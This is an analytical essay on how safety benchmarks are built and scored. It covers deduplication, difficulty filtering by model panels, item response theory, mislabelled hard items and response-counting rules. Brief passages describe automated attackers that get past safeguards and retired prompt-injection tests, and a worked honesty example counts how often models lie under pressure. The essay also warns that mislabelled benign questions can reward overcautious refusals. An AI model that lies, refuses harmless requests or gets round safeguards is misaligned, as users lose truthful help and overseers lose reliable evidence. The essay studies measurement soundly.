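*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that real frequencies are informative. Researchers at OpenAI took a uniform sample of ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. They used these replies to predict whether each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common after release. Among misbehaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the predictions were right 84% of the time. For those involving disallowed content, such as sexual material, they were right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for predictions from prompts chosen because they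 had caused failures before.

This is only indirect evidence about deduplication, because the team chose the second set of prompts for difficulty rather than just removing duplicates. The method's estimates of the rates for GPT-5.4 were also no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

### SafetyFlow's deduplication step

SafetyFlow is a system of AI agents that builds a safety benchmark in four days without human help. It starts with a pool of two million harmful prompts, almost half of them from existing datasets. One agent rewrites the prompts in the voices of different characters, such as a teacher or a gambler, and translates them into eight languages. The next agent removes near-copies by deleting prompts whose embeddings have a similarity above 0.75.

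On its own, this agent usually chose a threshold of 0.9, but Zhu and colleagues overruled it because too many similar prompts remained. The agents also tended to recommend fuzzy matching, which would have caught similarly structured sentences, but the researchers left it out because it would have taken too long on a pool this large.

The finished benchmark has 23,446 items and would have had 46,534 without deduplication. Deduplication also seems to help distinguish between models, since the gap between the highest and lowest safety scores was 33.4 percentage points with it and 27.6 without it.

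However, deduplication also removes much of what the previous agent added. Zhu and colleagues built versions of the benchmark with different agents switched off. Rewriting and translation add 9,148 items to the final benchmark without deduplication but only 2,078 with it, a reduction of about three quarters. Many of the lost items were probably redundant, but some may not have been. Multilingual embedding models are designed to give a sentence and its translation similar lists of numbers, so the rule can easily treat a Korean prompt as a copy of an English one. If a model refuses the English prompt but answers the Korean one, its score depends on which one is kept.

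The order of the steps creates another problem. After deduplication, a different agent tests the remaining prompts on a random set of models and drops any prompt that never produces an unsafe response. Suppose deduplication keeps one of ten wordings of a request, and the test models happen to refuse it. The agent then drops that wording, and the request disappears from the benchmark, even if one of the other nine would have produced an unsafe response. Testing before deduplication would avoid this, but it would require running the models on far more prompts.

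### SimpleQA Verified, stage by stage

Few teams publish the effect of each construction rule on a score. Haas and colleagues did so for SimpleQA Verified, their cleaned version of SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions from OpenAI. It is a capability benchmark, but its rules are similar to those that builders of safety benchmarks use. The scores are F-scores for one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro:

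| Stage | Questions left | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove similar questions by embedding | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Remove similar questions by shared words | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Respect publishers' limits on AI crawlers | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Resolve conflicting sources, non-numeric answers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
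| Resolve conflicting sources, numeric answers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range for numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Drop the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The first stage removed 1,231 questions so that no two would cite the same web page. From each group of questions that shared a page, the team kept one that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered incorrectly, or a random one if there was no such question. This rule selected for difficulty as well as removing repetition, so either effect could have caused the 0.8-point fall.

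The next two stages removed questions that resembled one another. The original set had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, probably because an annotator found an easy pattern to repeat. The team first used embeddings to identify 224 questions to remove. They then used TF-IDF, a method that compares the words in two texts and gives more weight to words that are rare in the dataset. They manually reviewed every pair with a similarity above 0.4 and removed another 207 questions. They again favoured keeping questions that leading models got wrong.

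In the fourth stage, the team removed 809 questions, 30% of those left, because their sources belonged to publishers that restrict how AI companies use their pages, not because of duplication or quality. Gemini attempts almost every question, so its F-score is close to its share of correct answers. Given the change in that score from 54.4 to 55.0, the exclusion identity implies that Gemini got roughly 53% of the removed questions right. For this model, at least, they were only slightly harder than the rest.

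The team next removed 637 questions to even out the answer types and, as a secondary aim, the topics. In the original set, 32.8% of the answers were dates and 24.1% were people's names, so a model that was bad at dates lost a lot of marks for one weakness.

Up to this point, the score had barely changed. It then rose by 4.4 points as the team removed 145 questions with ambiguous answers or conflicting sources, corrected others and began to accept approximate numbers. In the last stage, the team removed 73 questions that the leading models all answered correctly, to leave more room for improvement, and the score fell by 2.8 points.

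Gemini's final score was within half a point of its original score, although 77% of the questions had been removed. This is partly a coincidence, because the later rules pushed the score in opposite directions. Other models' scores changed more. Claude Sonnet 4 lost 4.4 points, Claude Opus 4 lost 4.0 and GPT-4o lost 3.5, while o4-mini gained 2.9. Claude Sonnet 4 led o4-mini by 2.6 points on the original set but trailed it by 4.7 on the reduced set. Haas and colleagues report scores for each stage only for Gemini, so it isn't clear which rule reversed the order. One likely cause is that the filtering used GPT-4o and an earlier Claude model to help choose which questions to keep.

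### Category quotas and the zero-failure bound

Safety benchmarks often have categories such as fraud, self-harm and hate speech, and a quota stops the largest from dominating the average. The usual way to enforce a quota is to delete items from the larger categories. This wastes evidence, and the loss matters most when a model seems perfectly safe.

Suppose a builder caps each category at 50 items and a model has no failures in the fraud category. If the model's true failure rate on such requests is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 50 independent items is (1 − p)⁵⁰. This chance drops to 5% when p is 5.8%. By the usual 95% standard, a perfect result on 50 items is therefore still compatible with a failure rate of about 6%. The bound shrinks as the number of items grows, and for large samples it is roughly three divided by that number:

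| Items in the category, all passed | Highest failure rate still compatible (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If the builder had collected 1,000 independent fraud items and kept only 50 to match the other categories, that reduction alone would raise the upper bound on the true failure rate from 0.3% to 6%, even though the published score would be zero in both cases.

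The calculation assumes that the items are independent, which is a good reason to remove or group near-copies. If the 50 fraud items are ten rewordings each of five requests, and the model treats all the rewordings of a request alike, there are only five independent tests and the bound is 45%. The bound also applies only to requests that resemble the items in the category, not to types of fraud that the builder left out.

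Builders can balance categories without deleting items by calculating unsafe rates for each category and averaging them. SafetyFlow calculates its overall score this way, so its seven main categories count equally even though they range from 1,069 to 7,552 items. The larger categories can still reveal rare failures.

### Dropping items on which all models agree

An item that every model passes or every model fails cannot help to rank them. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) removed both kinds from eight safety benchmarks that it had run on up to 192 models. Removing these and the items that lacked valid answers reduced the total from 5,255 items to 5,067.

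Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, did much the same before choosing small fixed subsets of six benchmarks. They dropped items whose results had almost no variance across the 29 to 82 models. The cutoff was so low that, in practice, it removed only items on which every model had the same result, including any that every model failed.

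Items that every model fails may be the most important in a safety benchmark, because they show a weakness that no developer has fixed. Suppose that in a set of 1,000 items, all the models pass 700, all fail 50, and they differ on the other 250. Model A fails 25 of those 250 and model B fails 50. On the full set, their unsafe rates are 7.5% and 10%. If a filter removes the items on which all the models get the same result, the rates on the remaining 250 are 10% and 20%. Model A ranks first either way, but the filter removes 50 of its 75 failures.

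The filter also makes the benchmark less useful for testing future models. If a new model is the first to refuse those 50 requests, its score on the filtered benchmark will not reflect the improvement. Nor will the score show if a new model is the first to fail one of the 700 easy items, which could happen when a change in training damages an old safeguard. A builder who wants a short test for ranking can still keep both groups in separate files and run them on each new model.

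### Item response theory

Removing unanimous items usually shortens a benchmark only a little. To make it much shorter, researchers use item response theory, a method from the design of human exams. It assumes that each model has a hidden level of safety, θ, and that each item has a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a. The chance that a model responds safely is then:

P(safe) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

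A model has a 50% chance of responding safely to an item when the model's safety level equals the item's difficulty. The item's discrimination determines how sharply that chance changes as the safety level moves above or below the difficulty. Take two items with a difficulty of 0 and two models with safety levels of −1 and 1. If an item's discrimination is 0.5, the models respond safely 38% and 62% of the time, so one response from each is weak evidence of which is safer. If the discrimination is 3, the figures are 5% and 95%, and one response from each will usually show which is safer. Software estimates these values from a table of which models passed which items, and auditors can use the estimates to look for faulty items.

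To shorten a test, researchers choose the items that give the most information about a model's safety level. An item's information is a² × P × (1 − P), where a is the item's discrimination and P is the model's probability of passing it. This is highest when the model has an even chance of passing. An item with a discrimination of 3 provides 2.25 units of information if the model passes it half the time, but only 0.09 if it passes 99% of the time. The method therefore gives low priority to items that a model is almost certain to pass, which are the items where a failure would be unexpected.

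Spagliardi and colleagues tested this approach on six safety benchmarks. Their adaptive test gives a model one item, updates the estimate of its safety level, and then chooses the most informative item for the new estimate. They fitted the item values on most of the models, checked the results on ten others, and repeated this with different random splits.

On AIR-Bench 2024, an adaptive test that chose different items for each model needed only six of the 5,694 items per model to rank the models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would be an identical order). Fixed sets of six items, which are easier to share and compare, reached between 0.83 and 0.89, and six random items reached 0.73. With 38 items, random selection reached 0.93 and the adaptive test 0.94. On SafetyBench, random selection did better than the adaptive test, reaching 0.90 with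 about 556 items, while the adaptive test was still at 0.82 with 3,000.

Such a ranking is useful, but six items can cover at most six of AIR-Bench's 314 detailed risk categories. If a generally cautious model readily helps people forge prescriptions, the short test will almost certainly miss that failure. The model would still rank near the top, and that rank could be correct, because one bad category out of 314 hardly changes the full score either.

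The method also assumes that safety is a single trait, which Spagliardi and colleagues acknowledge may not be true. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three factors, which they call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, best explained the results on their eight benchmarks. Models that did well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless ones, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Truthfulness was nearly unrelated to refusal strictness. A short test that ranks models on one scale would hide these differences.

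Estimates of discrimination can be unreliable too, because an item can easily look informative just by happening to separate the models the researchers had. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models into two halves and picked the 25 AdvBench items that discriminated best in the first half. With the ordinary method, these items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination in the second half. A statistical correction that pulls extreme estimates towards typical values raised this to 68%.

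### Rankings and rare failures

A short test may rank similar models incorrectly even when its overall rank correlation with the full benchmark is high. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, studied this on capability benchmarks, using the results of several hundred models. When models differ widely, almost any test will put most of them in the right order, which makes the overall correlation high. But on MMLU-Pro, no method of choosing ten questions could correctly order two models 3.5 points apart at least 80% of the time. Comparing fairly similar models often took as many as 250 questions, and at that size random selection was about as good as the more elaborate methods. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) warns that compressed benchmarks carry a persistent risk of large errors, and proposes a way to make random selection more stable.

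A subset of a benchmark can closely reproduce the full benchmark's ranking while omitting most of the failures. *MemRiskBench* (Jiang, Yuan and Li, 2026) has 120 scripted tasks for AI agents that remember information between sessions. The tasks are divided equally among five risks, including leaking one user's information to another and using information that a user has asked the agent to delete. The researchers compared ways to choose 24 of these tasks. Several produced almost the same ranking as the full benchmark, with correlations of about 0.96 to 0.98, but the resulting subsets contained only about 30% of the failures. A random subset of 24 tasks would contain about 20%.

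In another test, they set aside one of their five models and chose 24 tasks using the other four. The subset ranked those four perfectly and included all five risks, but 20 of its tasks tested how the agent handles conflicting memories, leaving one task for each of the other four risks. The excluded model was the most prone to leaks, passing only one of the 24 leakage tasks in the full benchmark. With a single leakage task, the subset could show that this model leaks, but not how often.

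The study tested only five models, all small enough to run on an ordinary computer, so its exact figures may not hold for larger systems, but the underlying problem is more general. A ranking depends on the differences between models, and a few dozen well-chosen items may be enough to estimate these. But finding a rare failure requires many items, because no selection rule can reliably pick in advance the item that will reveal it.

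Even a full benchmark is too small to reliably detect the rarest failures. If a model does something dangerous once in ten million conversations, a random sample of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing an example. A service with a hundred million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures every day.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) suggest a way to estimate such risks from a smaller test. For each query, they measure the probability that the model produces the harmful behaviour, even if it is tiny. The highest probabilities in a sample grow predictably as the sample gets larger, so researchers can extrapolate to about a thousand times as many queries as they tested. The method needs a varied sample that includes many queries the model nearly always handles safely, but a benchmark shortened for ranking has few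 of those left.

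## Selecting items by difficulty

Many benchmark builders keep only the items that most models fail, because a test that nearly every model passes can't show progress. Bowman and Dahl (2021) explain in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that easy items are an inefficient way to measure improvement. A few thousand items are usually enough to detect an improvement in accuracy from 80% to 81%, but detecting one from 98% to 98.1%, which removes the same proportion of errors, takes about a hundred times as many.

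Using difficult items saves money and can reveal failures that an easy test misses. But when difficulty is judged by how particular models perform, the benchmark partly reflects those models' weaknesses.

### How a panel filter works

The builder runs a panel of models on every item in the candidate pool and keeps the items that fewer than a set number of models pass. MMLU-Pro used such a filter, and so did BigCodeBench-Hard, which keeps 148 of the 1,140 programming tasks in BigCodeBench. One of its criteria is that fewer than half of the panel models solved the task. In a safety benchmark, passing means responding safely, so the same rule would keep the requests to which most of the panel responded unsafely.

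MMLU-Pro drops a question if more than four of eight models answer it correctly. If the models' answers were independent, a question that each model had a 90% chance of answering correctly would stay in the benchmark about 0.5% of the time. That figure would be 19% for a 70% chance, 64% for 50% and 94% for 30%. But real models share training data and methods, so they often make the same mistakes. A question that exposes a weakness shared by the eight models can stay in even if most other models would find it easy.

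### From AFLite to larger panels

Early filters used one model, mainly to remove shortcuts. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. If the item writers tended to use "not" in the contradictions, a model could spot many of them without reading the first sentence.

*Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) studies AFLite, an algorithm that removes items whose labels a simple classifier can easily predict. A language model first converts each item into a list of numbers. AFLite then splits the dataset at random many times, each time training a classifier on one part and using it to predict the labels in the other. It deletes the items whose labels the classifiers predict most reliably, and repeats until few predictable items remain.

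On SNLI, a large dataset of this kind, filtering reduced model accuracy from 92% to 62%, while people still did well. A model trained on the filtered data, about a third of the original, also did better on some tests designed to defeat shortcuts. On one, it scored 46%, compared with 28% for a model trained on all the data. Many of the deleted items probably contained shortcuts.

Bowman and Dahl objected that an item can also be easy because the filtering model has learned the relevant skill. The filter deletes such items anyway, so the benchmark may stop testing a skill that the task still requires. They also warned that this kind of filter favors models that differ from the filtering model, even if they are no better. Suppose the filtering model fails 100 of 1,000 items, and a new model also fails 100, but only 20 of the same ones. Both score 90% on the full set. On the 100 items that the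 filter keeps, the filtering model scores 0% and the new model scores 80%, because the filter deleted the other 80 items that the new model failed.

In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021), Phang, Chen and colleagues tested how much the choice of filtering model matters. They applied a version of AFLite to the evaluation items of four language datasets, once with each of 18 models. Stronger filtering models generally produced harder tests for every model tested. On MNLI, another inference dataset, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest model.

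The ranking also changed with the filtering model. A model built from the same pretrained model as the filter usually fell several places and never rose. Phang and colleagues note that some of the reordering may be noise, because all the models scored close to chance on the hardest sets, where a few lucky answers could change their order. These models are now old, and each filter used only one of them, so filtering with a panel of modern models may have a smaller effect.

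### Why a model's own vote can only lower its score

Justin Li shows that a panel member's own vote can never raise its score, provided that the benchmark scores the same answers that were used as votes. In a panel of four models, A, B, C and D, a rule might keep an item if fewer than two of them pass it. Whatever A does, the rule keeps the item if none of the other three passes it and removes it if two or more do. A's vote matters only when exactly one of the others passes. The rule then keeps the item if A fails it and removes it if A passes it, so A earns no credit on any item that its vote decides.

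Suppose the other three models all fail the same 60 items, and A passes 12 of them. On another 40 items, exactly one of the others passes, and A passes 20 of these. The filter keeps the first 60 items and the 20 others that A failed, so A scores 12 out of 80, or 15%.

Suppose an outside model, U, takes A's place on the panel. U also passes 20 of the 40 deciding items, but A passes only 10 of those 20. The filter keeps the 60 items and the 20 that U fails, 10 of which A passes. A's score is now 22 out of 80, or 27.5%, although its answers haven't changed.

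Li's general formula for A's gain from leaving the panel is:

gain = (e × s + l × (1 − s)) ÷ n

Here e is the number of items kept only when A votes, and A fails them all. The number kept only when U votes is l, and A passes them all. A's score on the set chosen with U is s, and n is the size of the set chosen with A. In the example, e and l are both 10, s is 0.275 and n is 80, so the gain is 10 ÷ 80, or 12.5 points. Neither term can be negative, so the gain can't be either. It is zero if swapping A for U doesn't change which items are kept.

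If a benchmark scores new answers instead of the ones used to select its items, the direction of the effect is no longer certain, because a model might solve an item on the second run that it failed on the first. But the model's strengths and weaknesses persist between runs, so the effect is unlikely to vanish entirely.

### The size of the penalty

Li measured the penalty on two capability benchmarks, BigCodeBench and MMLU, the older knowledge test that supplied many of MMLU-Pro's questions. Because the experiments used archived results, Li could try many panels without running any models. For each panel size, Li drew 100 random panels and applied the published threshold rule. Li produced one kept set by replacing a panel member with an outside model, and another by replacing a different member with the same outside model. The difference between the first member's scores on the two sets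 is the estimated penalty for its own vote.

On BigCodeBench, the penalty averaged 4.07 points with 8 models on the panel and 0.39 points with 96. It was roughly inversely proportional to panel size, as one might expect, since each model on a larger panel has a smaller share of the vote. On MMLU, it fell more slowly, from 6.48 points with 8 models to 1.03 with 64. With 8 models, the penalty on either benchmark is large enough to reverse a close comparison between a model on the panel and a model outside it.

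Testing a model on a different version of the same tasks removes only part of the penalty. BigCodeBench presents each task in two formats, a detailed description inside the code and a short instruction in ordinary language. When an 8-model panel voted using the detailed format, its members lost about 4 points in that format and 1.24 points in the other. Across panel sizes, about a third of the penalty carried over to the other format, whichever format the panel used to vote.

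Models that weren't on the selection panel can also score lower if other models from the same line were on it. Li compared 8-model panels containing four models from one line, such as Qwen or Llama, with panels that kept one of those four and replaced the other three with models of similar ability from different lines. Other models from the line scored 0.66 points lower on items selected using the concentrated panels, relative to unrelated models of similar ability. Li found this disadvantage in six of seven lines.

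The extra penalty from having a model's relatives on the panel is small, but adding more models doesn't necessarily remove it, because a larger random panel also tends to include more members of each line. On MMLU, this penalty stayed between 0.25 and 1.26 points at every panel size, while the penalty from the model's own vote kept shrinking as the panel grew.

These penalties may not noticeably change a published ranking. Li found that BigCodeBench-Hard and the full BigCodeBench ranked 935 of 11,628 pairs of models in a different order, but none of these differences was statistically reliable. Random sets of 148 tasks, the same size as BigCodeBench-Hard, usually produced between 615 and 975 changes, so selecting by difficulty caused no more reordering here than shortening the test at random would have.

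### Who changed places on MMLU-Pro

MMLU-Pro is harder to analyse because its builders did not publish the panel's votes. Li matched the text of its questions with the original MMLU and found that 6,580 of the 14,042 original questions remained. The builders also reviewed the questions after the model filter, and the published files don't show which step removed each missing question. Any effect could therefore come from the review as well as from the panel.

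Five of the eight panel models had archived results on MMLU. Compared with outside models of similar overall accuracy, they did an average of 1.68 points worse on the surviving questions than on the full set. The difference varied widely between models. Llama-2-13b lost 5.36 points, while Yi-6B gained 1.06.

Li then compared how these five models and 70 outside systems ranked on the surviving questions and on the full set. The order changed for 261 of 2,775 pairs, compared with 16 to 39 for random subsets with the same mix of subjects. This is weaker evidence against the filter than it appears, because most of the changes involved models that scored close to chance. On the surviving questions, the 31 weakest outside systems all scored between 24.2% and 27.3%, where guessing would give 25%. These differences are too small to show much about which system knows more.

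Among the 35 systems that scored at least 30%, 7 of 595 pairs changed places. With random subsets, 1 to 8 pairs did, so the filter had no detectable effect on the order of these stronger systems. Li chose the 30% cutoff after seeing the results, which makes this part of the analysis exploratory.

The changes were much clearer among descendants of the panel models, which other developers had trained further. When Li added 79 of these descendants, 36 pairs changed order by a statistically reliable amount. In all 36, the system that fell behind descended from Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b. Four of the eight panel models came from the Llama-2 line, so this result would be expected if the panel had selected questions that put that line at a disadvantage.

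Difficulty alone could also reorder models, so Li compared the surviving questions with random sets matched on subject, estimated difficulty and the position of the correct answer. The surviving questions changed the order of 315 of the 770 pairs of an outside system and a Llama-2-7b descendant, while the matched sets changed 34 to 44. The matched questions were still slightly easier, and the later review remains a possible cause. The result still makes it risky to use MMLU-Pro to compare a Llama-2 descendant with a model from another line.

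### A safety benchmark that barely depended on its panel

The most direct evidence from safety is more reassuring. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) describes a system that writes new test items for safety, privacy, hallucination and over-refusal. For safety, it bases harmful prompts on a database of real AI incidents. Three small models answer each batch of candidate items, and the system uses their results to decide whether to make the next batch easier or harder. A separate group of models then answers all the candidates, and an algorithm picks the final items, giving the most weight to those that divide this second group evenly.

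Deniz and colleagues repeated the process with a much stronger panel of models guiding the writing. The original panel of small Gemma, Llama and Qwen models refused 58.6% of the candidate prompts on average, while the new panel of GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash refused 76.8%. The two resulting benchmarks ranked the tested models almost identically, with a Kendall's tau of 0.928. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, so about 96% of pairs kept their order. For hallucination, tau was 0.969.

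All three replacement models were also ranked. A large penalty for panel members would probably have lowered their ranks and reduced the agreement, so the lack of such a reduction is encouraging.

However, the experiment changed only the panel that guided the writing. The models used for the final selection stayed the same, and their influence is closer to what Li measured. Deniz and colleagues also tried only one alternative panel, which they list as a limitation. The result shows that a builder can change the panel used to guide the difficulty of new prompts without much effect on the ranking, but not that every panel would choose the same items from a fixed pool.

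One comparison provides good evidence for selecting by difficulty. The hardest items in a pool of safety candidates separated 93% of model pairs by more than one point, while random sets of the same size from that pool separated 85%. The models being compared had taken no part in judging difficulty, so their own votes could not have produced the improvement.

### Wrong labels among the hardest items

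Models fail some items because the items are difficult and others because the answer key is wrong. A filter that keeps only the items a panel of models fails can't distinguish the two. Suppose 5% of the answer keys in a pool of 1,000 items are wrong, and the panel solves 80% of the valid items. The panel fails 190 of the 950 valid items. It is also marked wrong on the 50 with wrong keys, because its correct answers don't match them. The filter keeps all 240, and 50 of these, or about 21%, have wrong keys. A model that answered every item correctly would score only about 79% on the resulting benchmark.

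The problem gets worse as models improve, because they fail fewer valid questions while the wrong keys remain:

| Valid items the panel solves | Kept items with wrong keys, if the pool has 5% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 98% | 72% |

The calculation assumes that the panel never gives the same wrong answer as the key. If the panel matched the key's wrong answer on a fifth of the faulty questions, the 21% would fall to 17%.

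The last row of the table is the most relevant to safety, because good models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests. Suppose an annotator mislabels the question "Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix?" as harmful. Every good panel model answers it, the scorer counts the answers as unsafe, and the filter keeps the question as a difficult safety test. A later model can then improve its score by refusing. If such items make up much of the kept set, the benchmark will reward overcaution.

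*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of expert-level questions, is a good place to check for this problem because its builders also dropped questions that too many models could answer. The questions are specialised and hard to verify. The paper reports that reviewers did not have to check the full accuracy of a solution if this would take more than five minutes, and that they focused on whether each question followed the guidelines. After publication, the organisers offered rewards for finding major errors, recruited students from leading US universities to solve a sample of questions in full, and used the results to correct the dataset.

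A later audit, *HLE-Verified* (2026), sorts questions into verified, revised and uncertain. It classifies defects in the question, the explanation and the answer into 19 categories. For example, an answer may contradict the correct solution or be too vague to verify.

These audits support the general concern about unreliable answers, but they can't confirm the 21%, which depends on how many answer keys were wrong before filtering. An audit of the finished exam only covers questions that passed the filter. To test the prediction, auditors would also have to check a random sample of the rejected questions and see whether fewer of their keys were wrong.

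A smaller study used the same pattern of failures to find errors rather than to select items. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which tested language models on statistics exams, flagged every multiple-choice question that no model or only one model had answered correctly. A manual check then found that the answer key was wrong for two questions in a high school exam with 25 such questions, and for none in two other exams. Some of the remaining questions were genuinely difficult, but others depended on an image or on another question that the model could not see. A filter that kept the hardest questions would have kept all the flagged questions.

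Contested labels are also more common among difficult items. Five people had labelled each item in SNLI and MNLI, two of the four datasets that Phang and colleagues filtered. Annotators agreed less on the items that remained after strong filtering than on the full set, and their agreement was consistently high on the items removed in the first round. A builder who removes contested items and then selects for difficulty will therefore tend to keep the most contested of those left. ETHICS has a separate set for its contentious cases, which keeps them from being mixed with the difficult ones.

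### Plain requests that nobody tests any more

Selecting difficult items is riskier in a safety benchmark than in a test of knowledge. A model that can solve advanced mathematics problems can usually solve simple ones, so leaving out the simple ones loses little information. In a safety benchmark, however, a model may resist an elaborate jailbreak because its developer trained it on similar ones, yet comply with a blunt request in a form that the training didn't cover.

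Suppose a pool contains 1,000 harmful requests, and a filter keeps only the 100 that most models in a panel handle unsafely. The other 900 are plain requests that almost every panel model refuses. An older model complies with 30 of the difficult requests and none of the plain ones. Its successor complies with 25 of the difficult requests, but also with 45 of the plain ones, because further training damaged an old safeguard. The unsafe rate falls from 30% to 25% on the benchmark but rises from 3% to 7% on the full pool.

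Dropping items on which all models agree can hide the same kind of regression, but a difficulty filter is more misleading because it presents the remaining items as a harder test. Readers might reasonably assume that a model that does well on difficult requests does at least as well on easy ones.

The argument for difficult items is still strong. Deniz and colleagues compared their new prompts with an existing collection of safety tests. Five widely used models scored at least 93% on the existing tests but refused less than 70% of the new prompts. GPT-4o, for instance, scored 97.3% and 68.0% respectively. Anyone relying on the existing tests would have missed many failures.

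They caution that difficulty accounts for only part of the difference between the two rankings. The old collection averaged tests of whether a model refuses with tests of whether its output contains harmful language, and these favoured different models. The combined ranking had almost no correlation with the new one (tau = −0.016). Using only the refusal tests raised tau to 0.670. A harder benchmark can therefore rank models differently both because its items are harder and because it measures something else.

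### Difficult sets in OpenAI's system cards

AI developers also use difficult test sets to decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model in September, reports results on Production Benchmarks. OpenAI built these from conversations that represent challenging examples from real use, mainly cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally. It introduced them because models were doing so well on its older tests that progress had become hard to measure.

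The system card describes the tests as "deliberately created to be difficult" and therefore warns that "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." It includes a similar warning about its tests for users under 18. An October update, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), also has a section on challenging prompts.

Suppose a model responds unsafely to 30% of the conversations in a difficult set, and conversations like these make up one in 1,000 on a chatbot service. They would produce 3 unsafe responses in every 10,000 conversations, so a reader who took 30% as the everyday rate would overstate their contribution a thousandfold. The everyday rate also includes failures in ordinary conversations, which the difficult set doesn't measure and which could easily outnumber the failures in difficult ones.

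OpenAI also ran the tests without the safeguards added to the released model, such as classifiers that block harmful material. This makes the scores more useful for judging the model itself, but it is another reason not to treat them as estimates of what users encounter.

Comparisons with earlier models need similar care. OpenAI tested its models on a fixed set of prompts from automated attackers that it had instructed to get past the safeguards of earlier GPT models. GPT-6 Astra refused more of these prompts than GPT-5.5 Thinking or GPT-5.6 Sol did. OpenAI says this is expected because the prompts targeted earlier models.

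This bias could be large. Suppose 5% of attacks succeed against an old model and 5% succeed against a new one, independently. If the tester keeps only the attacks that succeeded against the old model, the old model will refuse none of them and the new model will refuse 95%. The benchmark would show a 95-point improvement even though the two models are equally vulnerable. Real attacks that work on one model often work on related models, so the actual bias should be smaller, but it still favours the new model.

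Half of OpenAI's prompts came from an attacker that it had not used to produce training data. This helps show that Astra had not simply learned to recognise attacks from training, but it doesn't remove the selection bias, because the attackers were targeting earlier models.

Another of OpenAI's tests largely avoids this problem. Its automated attackers converse with the model under test and adapt to its answers, so each model faces attacks tailored to it. Astra also did better than earlier models on this test, which is stronger evidence that it had really improved.

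### Keeping easy items and varying the panel

The easiest safeguard against an unnoticed regression is to keep a random sample of the easy items. In the example with 1,000 requests, a builder could publish the 100 difficult requests along with 300 of the 900 plain ones, and report the unsafe rate for each group. If a model complies with 30 of the difficult requests and none of the plain sample, the usual 95% bound puts its unsafe rate on plain requests at no more than about 1%. Its rate on the full pool is then between 3% and 3.9%. Without the plain sample, the exclusion identity would give a range of 3% to 93%.

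An older test that no longer separates the best models because it has become too easy can serve the same purpose. OpenAI retired two tests of prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a document or web page are meant to take control of the model, because recent models had nearly perfect scores. Running such tests before each release would still show whether a new model had lost a protection that earlier ones had, and publishing only a short statement of any failures would add little text to the system card.

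In Li's experiments, a larger panel reduced the penalty a model incurred from its own vote, but not the penalty from related models. Spreading the votes across model lines reduced the disadvantage for the line that had dominated the panel, though Li did not test whether this produces a better ranking overall. Phang and colleagues also suggest combining several different filtering models, but note that this costs much more and that the filter would still favour contested items. People would therefore still have to check the labels.

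Builders can also select items with one group of models and compare a different group on them. A model is then no longer penalized for its own vote, but some of the bias can remain if the two groups contain related models. SSP-Bench's original design kept its panels separate, but all of them included models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families.

When builders can't keep panel models out of the comparison, Li recommends reporting those models and any closely related ones separately from the rest. The benchmark's documentation should name the panel and state the threshold, how the rule treats ties, and whether the same answers were used both to filter items and to score the panel models. The builders should also keep each panel model's result on every item, so that others can rerun the filter with a different panel.

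This information makes some close results easier to interpret. If a panel member beats an outside model when scored on the same answers used in the vote, the member's own vote can't have inflated its score. If the outside model is two points ahead and the panel had only eight models, the filter could account for the entire lead. Running both models on a random sample of the rejected items would help show which is better on the original pool.

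## Choosing which responses count towards the score

Benchmark builders can run a model on every item they kept and still leave many of its responses out of the score. A response may be a refusal, gibberish or a remark that the model must be in a test. A filter may block the request before it reaches the model, or the judges may disagree about the answer. Builders have to decide whether each of these outcomes counts as safe, counts as unsafe, earns partial credit or is left out of the score.

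Dropping responses changes the number of responses over which the rate is calculated. An item filter removes the same items for every model, but a rule about responses can remove half of one model's results and a tenth of another's. A response rule can therefore change a ranking more easily than an item filter can.

### One set of results, two rankings

Suppose an honesty benchmark like MASK compares what two models say under pressure with what they believe, using 1,000 prompts.

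| Outcome | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Lies | 100 | 150 |
| Honest answers | 400 | 750 |
| No clear belief | 500 | 100 |
| Lies as a share of all prompts | 10% | 15% |
| Lies as a share of prompts with a clear belief | 20% | 16.7% |

A lies less often than B over all prompts, but more often than B when it has a belief to contradict. A company that wants to know how often users would hear a lie in these situations needs the rate over all prompts. That rate doesn't show that much of A's good result comes from having no belief to contradict. A researcher who wants to know whether a model says what it believes needs the rate over only the prompts where the model has a belief, but this doesn't show how seldom A is in a position to lie.

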